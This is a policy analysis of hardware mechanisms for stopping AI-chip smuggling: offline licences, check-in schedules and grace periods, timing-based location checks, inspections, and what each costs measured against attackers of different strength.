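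Nvidia does use a lock in the software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a licence over the network. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine without a licence starts at full speed and slows down after 20 minutes. After 24 hours it can no longer use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. The limits are in software on the customer's machine, and for some uses Nvidia relies on the licence agreement alone. That may be enough for paying customers, but a lock meant to stop smugglers has to be in the chip.

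### Licences that run out

Researchers call the chip-based version offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection and someone can carry the licence to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a licence that sets how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same mechanism to let governments pause AI development.

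Petrie gives the most detailed design, which works as follows.

1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator. For a chip on an isolated network, an email is enough.
2. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
3. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, its own number, and that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has used before.
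4. The chip permanently records the serial number and starts counting down the allowance.
5. At zero, the chip stops computing until it has another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.75 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, the licence lasts 6.6 days. He estimated that a first version would take about three months to develop and a more robust version six months.

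### How long a diverted chip can run

Suppose a smuggler diverts a chip at a random moment and it never answers again. Checks fall every *T* days, and the verifier allows a grace period of *G* days after a missed check before it flags or stops the chip. The wait until the next check is anything from zero to *T* days, so the chip runs for

*T* ÷ 2 + *G* days on average, and *T* + *G* days at most

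With checks every 30 days and a 14-day grace period, that is 29 days on average and 44 at most. The last column compares the average with a four-year working life (1,461 days).

| Time between checks | Grace period | Average | Maximum | Average as share of working life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 10.5 days | 14 days | 0.7% |
| 1 day | 14 days | 14.5 days | 15 days | 1.0% |
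| 30 days | 14 days | 29 days | 44 days | 2.0% |
| 90 days | 30 days | 75 days | 120 days | 5.1% |
| 365 days | 30 days | 212.5 days | 395 days | 14.5% |

The maximum is a better guide to organised smuggling, because a smuggler who knows the schedule will move the chip just after it passes a check. If shipping takes ten days, a 44-day limit leaves 34 days for computing and a 14-day limit leaves four.

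If the lock works, a smuggler can use the chip only for the number of days these figures give. For a $30,000 chip, 29 days out of four years is worth about $600, so few people would bother to smuggle it. Without a lock, the chip may go on running for years, and the figures are only the time it takes investigators to get a lead. An early lead still helps, because the shell company that bought the chips may still have an office and a bank account after 44 days but has probably disappeared after 395.

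The strength of the lock matters more than the schedule. Suppose a smuggler has a 10% chance of disabling the lock on a new chip, perhaps by tampering with its firmware, and can then use the chip for its full four years. With monthly checks and 14 days' grace, the expected use rises from 29 days to

0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 1,461 ≈ 172 days

Changing to weekly checks with a week's grace would reduce this only to 156 days, while halving the chance of breaking the lock would reduce it to 101 days.

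### Clocks, counters and old licences

These figures also assume that the chip can measure how much time has passed. Petrie's meter measures use by counting clock cycles, which stop while the chip is switched off. An owner could collect a 30-day licence every month for a year while the chip sat in a warehouse, then ship it to China with 360 days of licensed computing still unused. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for signed proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

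O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a real-time clock to track the date, so that unused licences expire. But the owner may be able to stop the clock or set it back. Nvidia's licence system for virtual machines refuses a licence if the customer's clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, but this check cannot protect a chip that never contacts the server. It also blocks some honest customers, since Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* lists a missed daylight saving change on one of the machines as a common cause of the mismatch.

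The chip also has to record which licences it has used. If it keeps that record in ordinary flash memory, an owner who restores an earlier copy can use the same licence indefinitely. Fuses are safer because nobody can reverse them, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence burns one fuse, each would have to run for about 15 days for 100 fuses to last four years, or 49 days for 30 fuses. Restarts make the shortage worse, because in Petrie's design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. A chip that restarted every week would need 209 licences in four years.

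In Petrie's alternative, the chip produces a request containing a new random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs that request. The scheme needs no record of old licences because an old licence will not match the new request, and nobody can stockpile licences for requests that the chip has not yet made. However, a chip that restarts while the regulator's server is down cannot work until the server returns, whatever grace period the verifier allows.

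The meter has a similar weakness. O'Gara and colleagues note that constantly saving its fast-changing count would wear out flash memory, so a chip might save it only once an hour. An owner who cut the power just before each save could then get almost an hour of uncounted work each time. They propose adding a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the count when the power fails.

### Honest reasons for silence

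Many chips with honest owners will also miss check-ins. Military and intelligence agencies run classified networks with no connection to the internet, and some AI developers isolate their machines to protect their models from theft. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with isolated networks as an open problem for location checks. Other chips are in storage, waiting for a data centre to open, or have just been transferred to a new owner. Power cuts and network faults can take a whole site offline at once.

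Repairs probably explain few of the missed check-ins. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about five of them (0.45%) a year. The rate may be higher at other data centres.

Offline licensing can limit how long an isolated chip runs, but it does not show where the chip is. An office in Malaysia could email the regulator the identity numbers of chips in Shanghai, then forward the licences there. The regulator could ask for a location in the application, but without a timed reply from the chip, it would have to trust the owner's answer.

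Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would also work for offline chips. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Staff would still have to check for swapped serial numbers, and a classified site might refuse to send out hardware that had held secret data.

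### How much silence proves

Suppose a verifier tracks 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are in China and silent. The table shows how likely a silent chip is to be in China, depending on how many of the 99,000 honest chips are silent too.

| Share of honest chips that are silent | Silent honest chips | Chance that a silent chip is in China |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 495 | 67% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 17% |
| 20% | 19,800 | 5% |

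In the middle case, a silent chip is 17 times as likely to be in China as a chip picked at random from the whole registry. Silence is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak grounds for a penalty because a lock that disabled every silent chip would disable about five legitimate chips for each smuggled one.

A longer silence is stronger evidence that a chip has been smuggled, because most outages end within hours or days. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting noDpuLogsWarning Alerts* describes a warning that appears when part of a server has sent no logs for ten minutes. The warning is useful to technicians, but almost every such silence will have an innocent cause. If 5% of chips that haven't been smuggled are silent on a given day but only 0.5% stay silent for 44 days, waiting 44 days raises the chance that a silent chip is in China from 17% to 67%, but also lets the smuggler use the chip during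 that time.

Investigators can also look for patterns, because 1,000 chips sold to one new reseller that all stop checking in during the same week are much more suspicious than 1,000 scattered failures. Owners could reduce the number of unexplained missed check-ins by declaring isolated networks and stored chips in advance. Smugglers would make the same declarations, as the customer in the Super Micro case allegedly did when it claimed to be storing its servers. The verifier would therefore have to test some declarations with inspections or return requests.

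### Frequent checks with a long grace period

Shortening the check-in interval need not make chips less reliable for legitimate users. If the licence server fails, an otherwise working chip stops only if the outage outlasts its grace period. With a 14-day grace period, daily and monthly checks both withstand a two-week outage, but daily checks cut a smuggler's average use of a chip from 29 days to 14.5. Frequent checks are easy on a connected network. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry in every licence, and a chip that burns a fuse for each one would soon run out of fuses, so those chips need longer licences.

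Cutting the grace period is riskier. In the example of 100,000 chips, going from monthly checks with 14 days' grace to daily checks with one day's grace would shorten the use of each smuggled chip by 27.5 days, or 27,500 chip-days in total. A single server failure that stopped every honest chip for a day would lose 99,000 chip-days. A government might still accept that trade if it cared far more about limiting computing in China than about lost business elsewhere. The short leases simulated for 5G CATS worked well despite occasional slow replies, but a failed server would affect every chip at once.

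The owner also depends on whoever issues the licences. Petrie sees an advantage in regulators being able to delay licences widely if an AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. The same power would let a foreign government stop the machines in a German or Malaysian data centre during a trade dispute. A long grace period would give the owner time to negotiate, but the chips would still stop when it ended.

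Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, possibly two-thirds of an approved group. As with landmarks run by several states, no single regulator could then cut off a customer. With three regulators, forging licences would also take two stolen signing keys, whereas with one regulator a single stolen key would unlock every chip that trusts it. A system that only reports avoids these risks because chips keep working after a missed check. It can also check connected chips every day.

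## What hardening would cost against each tier of attacker

A system that only reports where chips are needs little more than servers and software, so IAPS estimated in 2024 that it would cost under $1 million over several years. Defending against better-funded attackers requires more landmarks, stronger firmware, inspectors and eventually new chips, and there are few cost estimates for most of these.

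### What the landmarks cost

IAPS estimates that a landmark costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance, but calls these figures extremely tentative. It expected several dozen landmarks to be enough. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) reports that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* gives a range of 39 to 500. The table applies IAPS's prices to both ends of that range. The last column divides the five-year cost by 100,000 chips, roughly the number that Nvidia says its location tool covers.

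| Landmarks | Cost over three years | Cost over five years | Five-year cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | $0.29–0.88 million | $0.45–1.38 million | $4–14 |
| 500 | $3.75–11.25 million | $5.75–17.75 million | $58–178 |

With 39 landmarks, the total cost over three years stays under $1 million even at the highest prices. With 500 landmarks, it is several times IAPS's estimate, but the cost per chip is still less than 1% of a $30,000 chip's price.

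These prices leave out most of the staff needed to write the software, maintain the registry and follow up failed checks. Ten people at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $12.5 million over five years, about nine times the highest figure for 39 landmarks.

Extra landmarks are cheap compared with some of the attacks they make harder. One more server in Gdansk would cost $11,500 to $35,500 over five years, and an attacker might pay more than that for a single month of leased fibre from Kaliningrad. But the server would not expose a relay that adds only 1 millisecond unless the verifier could also tighten its time limit. Once a landmark is close enough, the main obstacle to tightening that limit is the time the chip takes to sign, which more servers would not shorten.

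### Timing compared with inspections

In their CSET report, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged ways of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they had reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or timing. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The CSET team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

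Avellar and Grunewald partly disagree. They rate timing, on-site inspections and random return requests as highly effective, video inspections as moderately effective, and checks of export documents as weak. Return requests resemble mail-in inspections, which CSET rejected, but the 24-to-48-hour deadline may make cheating harder.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timing with physical inspections. For each scenario, they estimated both methods' costs and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario.

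By a rough calculation, timing checks would cost less than site visits and could be done more often. If 100,000 chips were spread over 500 data centres and each visit cost $10,000, visiting every site once a year for five years would cost $25 million. Even 500 landmarks for timing checks would cost at most $17.75 million, and could check every connected chip daily.

Feldgoise still says timing has serious limitations. According to R Street Institute, the CSET report notes that some controlled chips lack the protected area needed to sign replies, and that chips can lose their connection. Feldgoise also says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

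Timing checks also lose their advantage per dollar against an owner who has copied the device keys. That owner passes every check, so no amount of spending on timing would reveal the missing chips, while an inspector with a list of chips could notice that they are gone. This is a good reason to follow CSET's advice and supplement timing checks with a small number of physical inspections.

Some of those visits should go to sites that pass the timing check. Suppose ten of 100 data centres have secretly sent their chips abroad, seven of them carelessly and three with copied keys. BIS can make 20 visits, and a visit always exposes a diversion. If BIS chose sites at random, it would expect to catch two of the ten. Suppose instead that the timing check flags the seven careless sites and, by mistake, eight honest ones. If BIS visits those 15 and picks the other five at random from the sites that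 passed, it can expect to catch about seven. But each of the three sites with copied keys then has only a 6% chance of a visit, down from 20%, and would have no chance of one without the random visits.

### What a useful inspection requires

An inspector needs to know what should be on the site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with a special approval called validated end-user status, and it could extend that rule. CNAS (2025) recommends that companies notify BIS when they export chips, re-export them or transfer their ownership. These notices would cost little and also keep the registry up to date.

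Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit its licence, inventory, rack layout and shipping records before the visit, along with the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then check those people's identities, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. The identity check matters because one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

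Video is cheaper but easier to fake. An owner can stage the scene or generate the footage with AI, although this is harder when an auditor directs the camera live.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the agency's resource gap, and suggest that accredited private auditors do some of the work. No system for accrediting them exists yet. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three cases likely made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget in profit.

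### Firmware, enclosures and new chips

CSET considered putting the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. R Street Institute reports that software was the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware was the most secure, but it cannot help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware, which R Street dismisses as the least bad of the three. But only firmware can cover existing chips without leaving the signing to software that the chips' owners control.

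The work need not take long. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Reuters, 2025) reported that Nvidia had built a location feature as an optional software update, using the GPUs' confidential-computing functions. Petrie estimated that a robust version of his licensing firmware would take six months. If this work took as long, the labour of 20 engineers at $250,000 a year would cost $2.5 million, or $25 for each of 100,000 chips.

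A $1 million prize for finding flaws before smugglers do, of the kind CNAS recommended in 2024, would add $10 per chip and might attract researchers who would otherwise have no reason to look. A large smuggling operation could still offer more for a flaw, because it would stand to gain $60 million if it expected to make $6,000 on each of 10,000 chips.

Physical protection could make it harder to extract keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened the server, but this is little help if the server is in China, where no inspector can see it. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the keys when someone breaks in, so the chip can no longer pass a location check. Both kinds also inconvenience honest owners, whose technicians have to open servers for repairs.

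Suppose a tamper-responsive enclosure adds $1,000 to the price of a server with eight GPUs. If one server in 20 needs opening each year and each visit to restore its keys costs $1,000, that adds an average of $250 per server over five years, bringing the total to about $156 per GPU. An attacker might still reach the keys through the power supply if the enclosure doesn't protect it.

Replacing keys with the hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would take GPU time, because the fingerprints have to be recorded before each chip is sold. If an hour of GPU time is worth $3, recording enough for five years of daily checks would cost about $35 per chip, or about $850 for hourly checks.

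The only published hardware price is for much simpler chips. Semiconductor Engineering cites a 2020 analysis by the chip maker Infineon in which secure provisioning, the process of installing keys safely, raised a microcontroller's price from $2 to $5. An extra $3 would hardly matter on a $30,000 GPU, and Nvidia's GPUs already contain keys. The main expense would be designing and testing better protection for those keys, or adding a trustworthy clock or a radio. A $100 million redesign would add $100 per chip if Nvidia sold a million chips. A radio would also need a base station at every approved site.

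The time it takes to replace older chips is a bigger problem than the price of hardening. If the number of chips in use stayed constant and each lasted five years, only 40% would have the new protection two years after its launch. Smugglers could buy the older models in the meantime.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Main attack it addresses | Basis for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing with existing keys | Under $1 million for several years | Nvidia had built a version by December 2025 | Relay over ordinary internet connections | IAPS, 2024 |
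| Network of 500 landmarks | $5.75–17.75 million over five years | About a year for timing checks in general | Short relays; one corrupt landmark | IAPS's 2024 prices and CSET's 2026 upper figure |
| Signing in firmware | $25 per chip | 3–6 months for a similar design | Altered agents and drivers | Assumed staffing |
| On-site inspections | $10,000 per visit | Already in use | Replicas, missing chips, copied keys | Assumed price |
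| Tamper-responsive enclosures | $156 per chip | Requires new or refitted servers | Physical extraction of keys | Assumed prices |
| Redesigned chips | $3 for provisioning, $100 for design | The next chip generation or later | Flaws in permanent code; weak clocks | Semiconductor Engineering's 2020 figure and an assumed design budget |

### What an attacker pays per chip

An attacker has fixed costs, such as finding a flaw and hiring experts, and also has to do some work on every chip. The cost per chip is

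fixed cost ÷ number of chips + work per chip

Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to carry out. Attacking ten chips would cost $102,000 per chip, far more than each is worth, while attacking 10,000 would cost $2,100 per chip. The last two columns show what happens if the verifier makes the attack harder to develop or harder to repeat.

| Number of chips | Original attack | Development costs $10 million | Work costs $10,000 per chip |
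|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $102,000 | $1,002,000 | $110,000 |
| 100 | $12,000 | $102,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,100 | $3,000 | $10,100 |

Making an attack ten times as expensive to develop would deter an operation with 100 chips, but it would add only $900 per chip for one with 10,000. For a large operation, the work on each chip matters much more. Fixing firmware flaws mainly raises the development cost, whereas enclosures and a different key in every chip raise the cost of repeating the attack on each chip. A class break undermines both enclosures and separate keys by removing most of the work per chip.

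Real smuggling operations are big enough to spread their fixed costs over many chips. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Those chips were worth about $37,500 each, and the original attack would have added $2,125 per chip, or less than 6%. Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Epoch AI, also suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in Malaysia than it imported, though this does not establish where the missing chips are. Spread over 20,000 chips, the fixed cost would fall to $50 per chip.

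Whether an attack pays depends on the smuggling premium, which is how far the price in China exceeds the legal price. Smugglers rarely disclose their margins, so the next table uses several assumed values, net of the costs of shipping and front companies.

| Margin on a $30,000 chip | Chips needed to recover the cost of the original attack |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | Never recovered |
| $3,000 | 1,000 |
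| $6,000 | 250 |
| $15,000 | 77 |

A margin of 20% would therefore be enough for an operation of a few hundred chips. But if the work cost $10,000 per chip, no operation of any size could profit at that margin. A state that wants computing power for its own use might pay anyway.

The risk of losing the chips can matter more than the cost of the attack. If chips are worth $30,000 each and authorities seize 10% of shipments, the smuggler's cost for each chip that gets through rises from $2,100 to about $5,700. For 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to adding about $36 million to the development cost. But a timing check by itself imposes no such loss, because BIS cannot seize hardware already running in Shanghai. The check can only help investigators intercept later shipments by the same route.

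### How the measures compare by tier

IAPS thinks an imperfect timing check would probably deter covert attackers. That is true only if they fear discovery enough to avoid attacks that would usually work. The table also shows what each measure would do against attackers who try anyway.

| Measure | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing with existing keys | Probably enough | Stops ordinary relays, but not copied keys or some leased fibre | Raises costs and exposes occasional mistakes |
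| More landmarks | Rarely necessary | Makes short relays across borders harder | Can corrupt landmarks or copy keys |
| Signing in firmware, with audits | Stops casual tampering | Forces the attacker to find or buy a flaw | Can afford to search for flaws |
| Random inspections | Confirm the records | Best way to find missing chips and decoys | Work only where inspectors can enter |
| Tamper-responsive enclosures | Not worth the inconvenience | Add work on every chip | Slow down a laboratory that has chips to practise on |
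| Redesigned chips | Unnecessary | Could make key extraction unprofitable | Best chance of resistance, but unproven |

Against the minimal tier, the verifier could probably stop at the first row. Better firmware and random inspections would be a sensible next step against the covert tier, because inspections can expose a diversion even if the timing system has failed completely. Spending more on landmarks alone would not protect against copied keys.

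No row in the table meets IAPS's standard for the open tier, which is provable security. IAPS still sees value in using imperfect checks against states. A state would have to build and constantly maintain its deception, which would make an illicit computing cluster more expensive, and it would occasionally make a mistake that lets regulators act against its smuggling network.

### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

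The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that tracking may be infeasible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That objection is much less convincing now, because Nvidia has since told overseas cloud providers to use its location software, and researchers have received replies from a working B200 in less than a millisecond. The association also called the mandates untested, and the system's performance against owners who try to deceive it is still untested.

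Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A delay bound indeed gives no evidence about who is using a chip, but the check can still help find a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore under export rules and is actually in Shanghai. The article also argues that the burden would fall on honest companies. The landmarks would cost them little, but repeated false alarms could take up a lot of staff time.

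R Street Institute objects that the system would create two new targets for hackers. One is a network path to the protected part of each chip, and the other is the landmark network, which attackers could flood with traffic or confuse by manipulating delays. The chip needs no network connection of its own if the server's ordinary processor relays the messages, though the code that handles challenges could still contain flaws. Flooding the landmarks would temporarily prevent checks, but it would not stop chips from working unless they also had a lock.

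R Street adds that smugglers could put chips in places where the location estimate is ambiguous. That would work against a verifier that passes ambiguous cases. A verifier that passes chips only when their delay bound excludes forbidden territory would reject the smuggled chips, along with legitimate chips in the same places.

CSIS is concerned about whether built-in controls would preserve trust in American technology and whether they can replace enforcement by institutions. Lost trust could cost far more than the system itself. If one worried customer cancelled an order for 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, Nvidia would lose $30 million in sales, more than the highest estimate for running 500 landmarks for five years. IAPS also expects an opposite effect, because better detection of diversion could reduce the need for export bans and licence requirements that cover whole countries.

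Supporters try to limit the loss of trust by ruling out remote locks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites bill text saying that the bill does not require anything that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This answers one of Nvidia's main public objections, but it also means a smuggled chip could keep running after failing a check.

IAPS compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is useful because it stops crude messages even though sophisticated ones get through. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check only needs to make evasion more expensive. Feldgoise says enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

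The costs support their case. Over five years, 500 landmarks would cost at most as much as about 590 chips at $30,000 each. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, so the landmarks would cost at most 0.13% of the price of those chips. Even if staff and investigations made the whole system ten times as expensive, the figure would be 1.3%. A chip's price is only a rough measure of the value to the United States of keeping it out of China, but the check could miss most smugglers and still be worth the money.

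This argument fails if officials treat a pass as proof. In the example of 100 data centres, a timing check more than tripled the number of smugglers caught but made inspectors less likely to visit the most careful ones. A government that cut its inspection budget because the timing results looked good could be worse off against covert and open attackers.

The Chip Security Act leaves room for that mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose between physical checks and software, but Rehman reads the version the House committee passed as giving that choice to the Commerce Department. On either reading, one method could be enough to comply, and the physical option calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques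 that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That wording favours timing checks with existing keys, updated firmware and inspections over redesigned chips.
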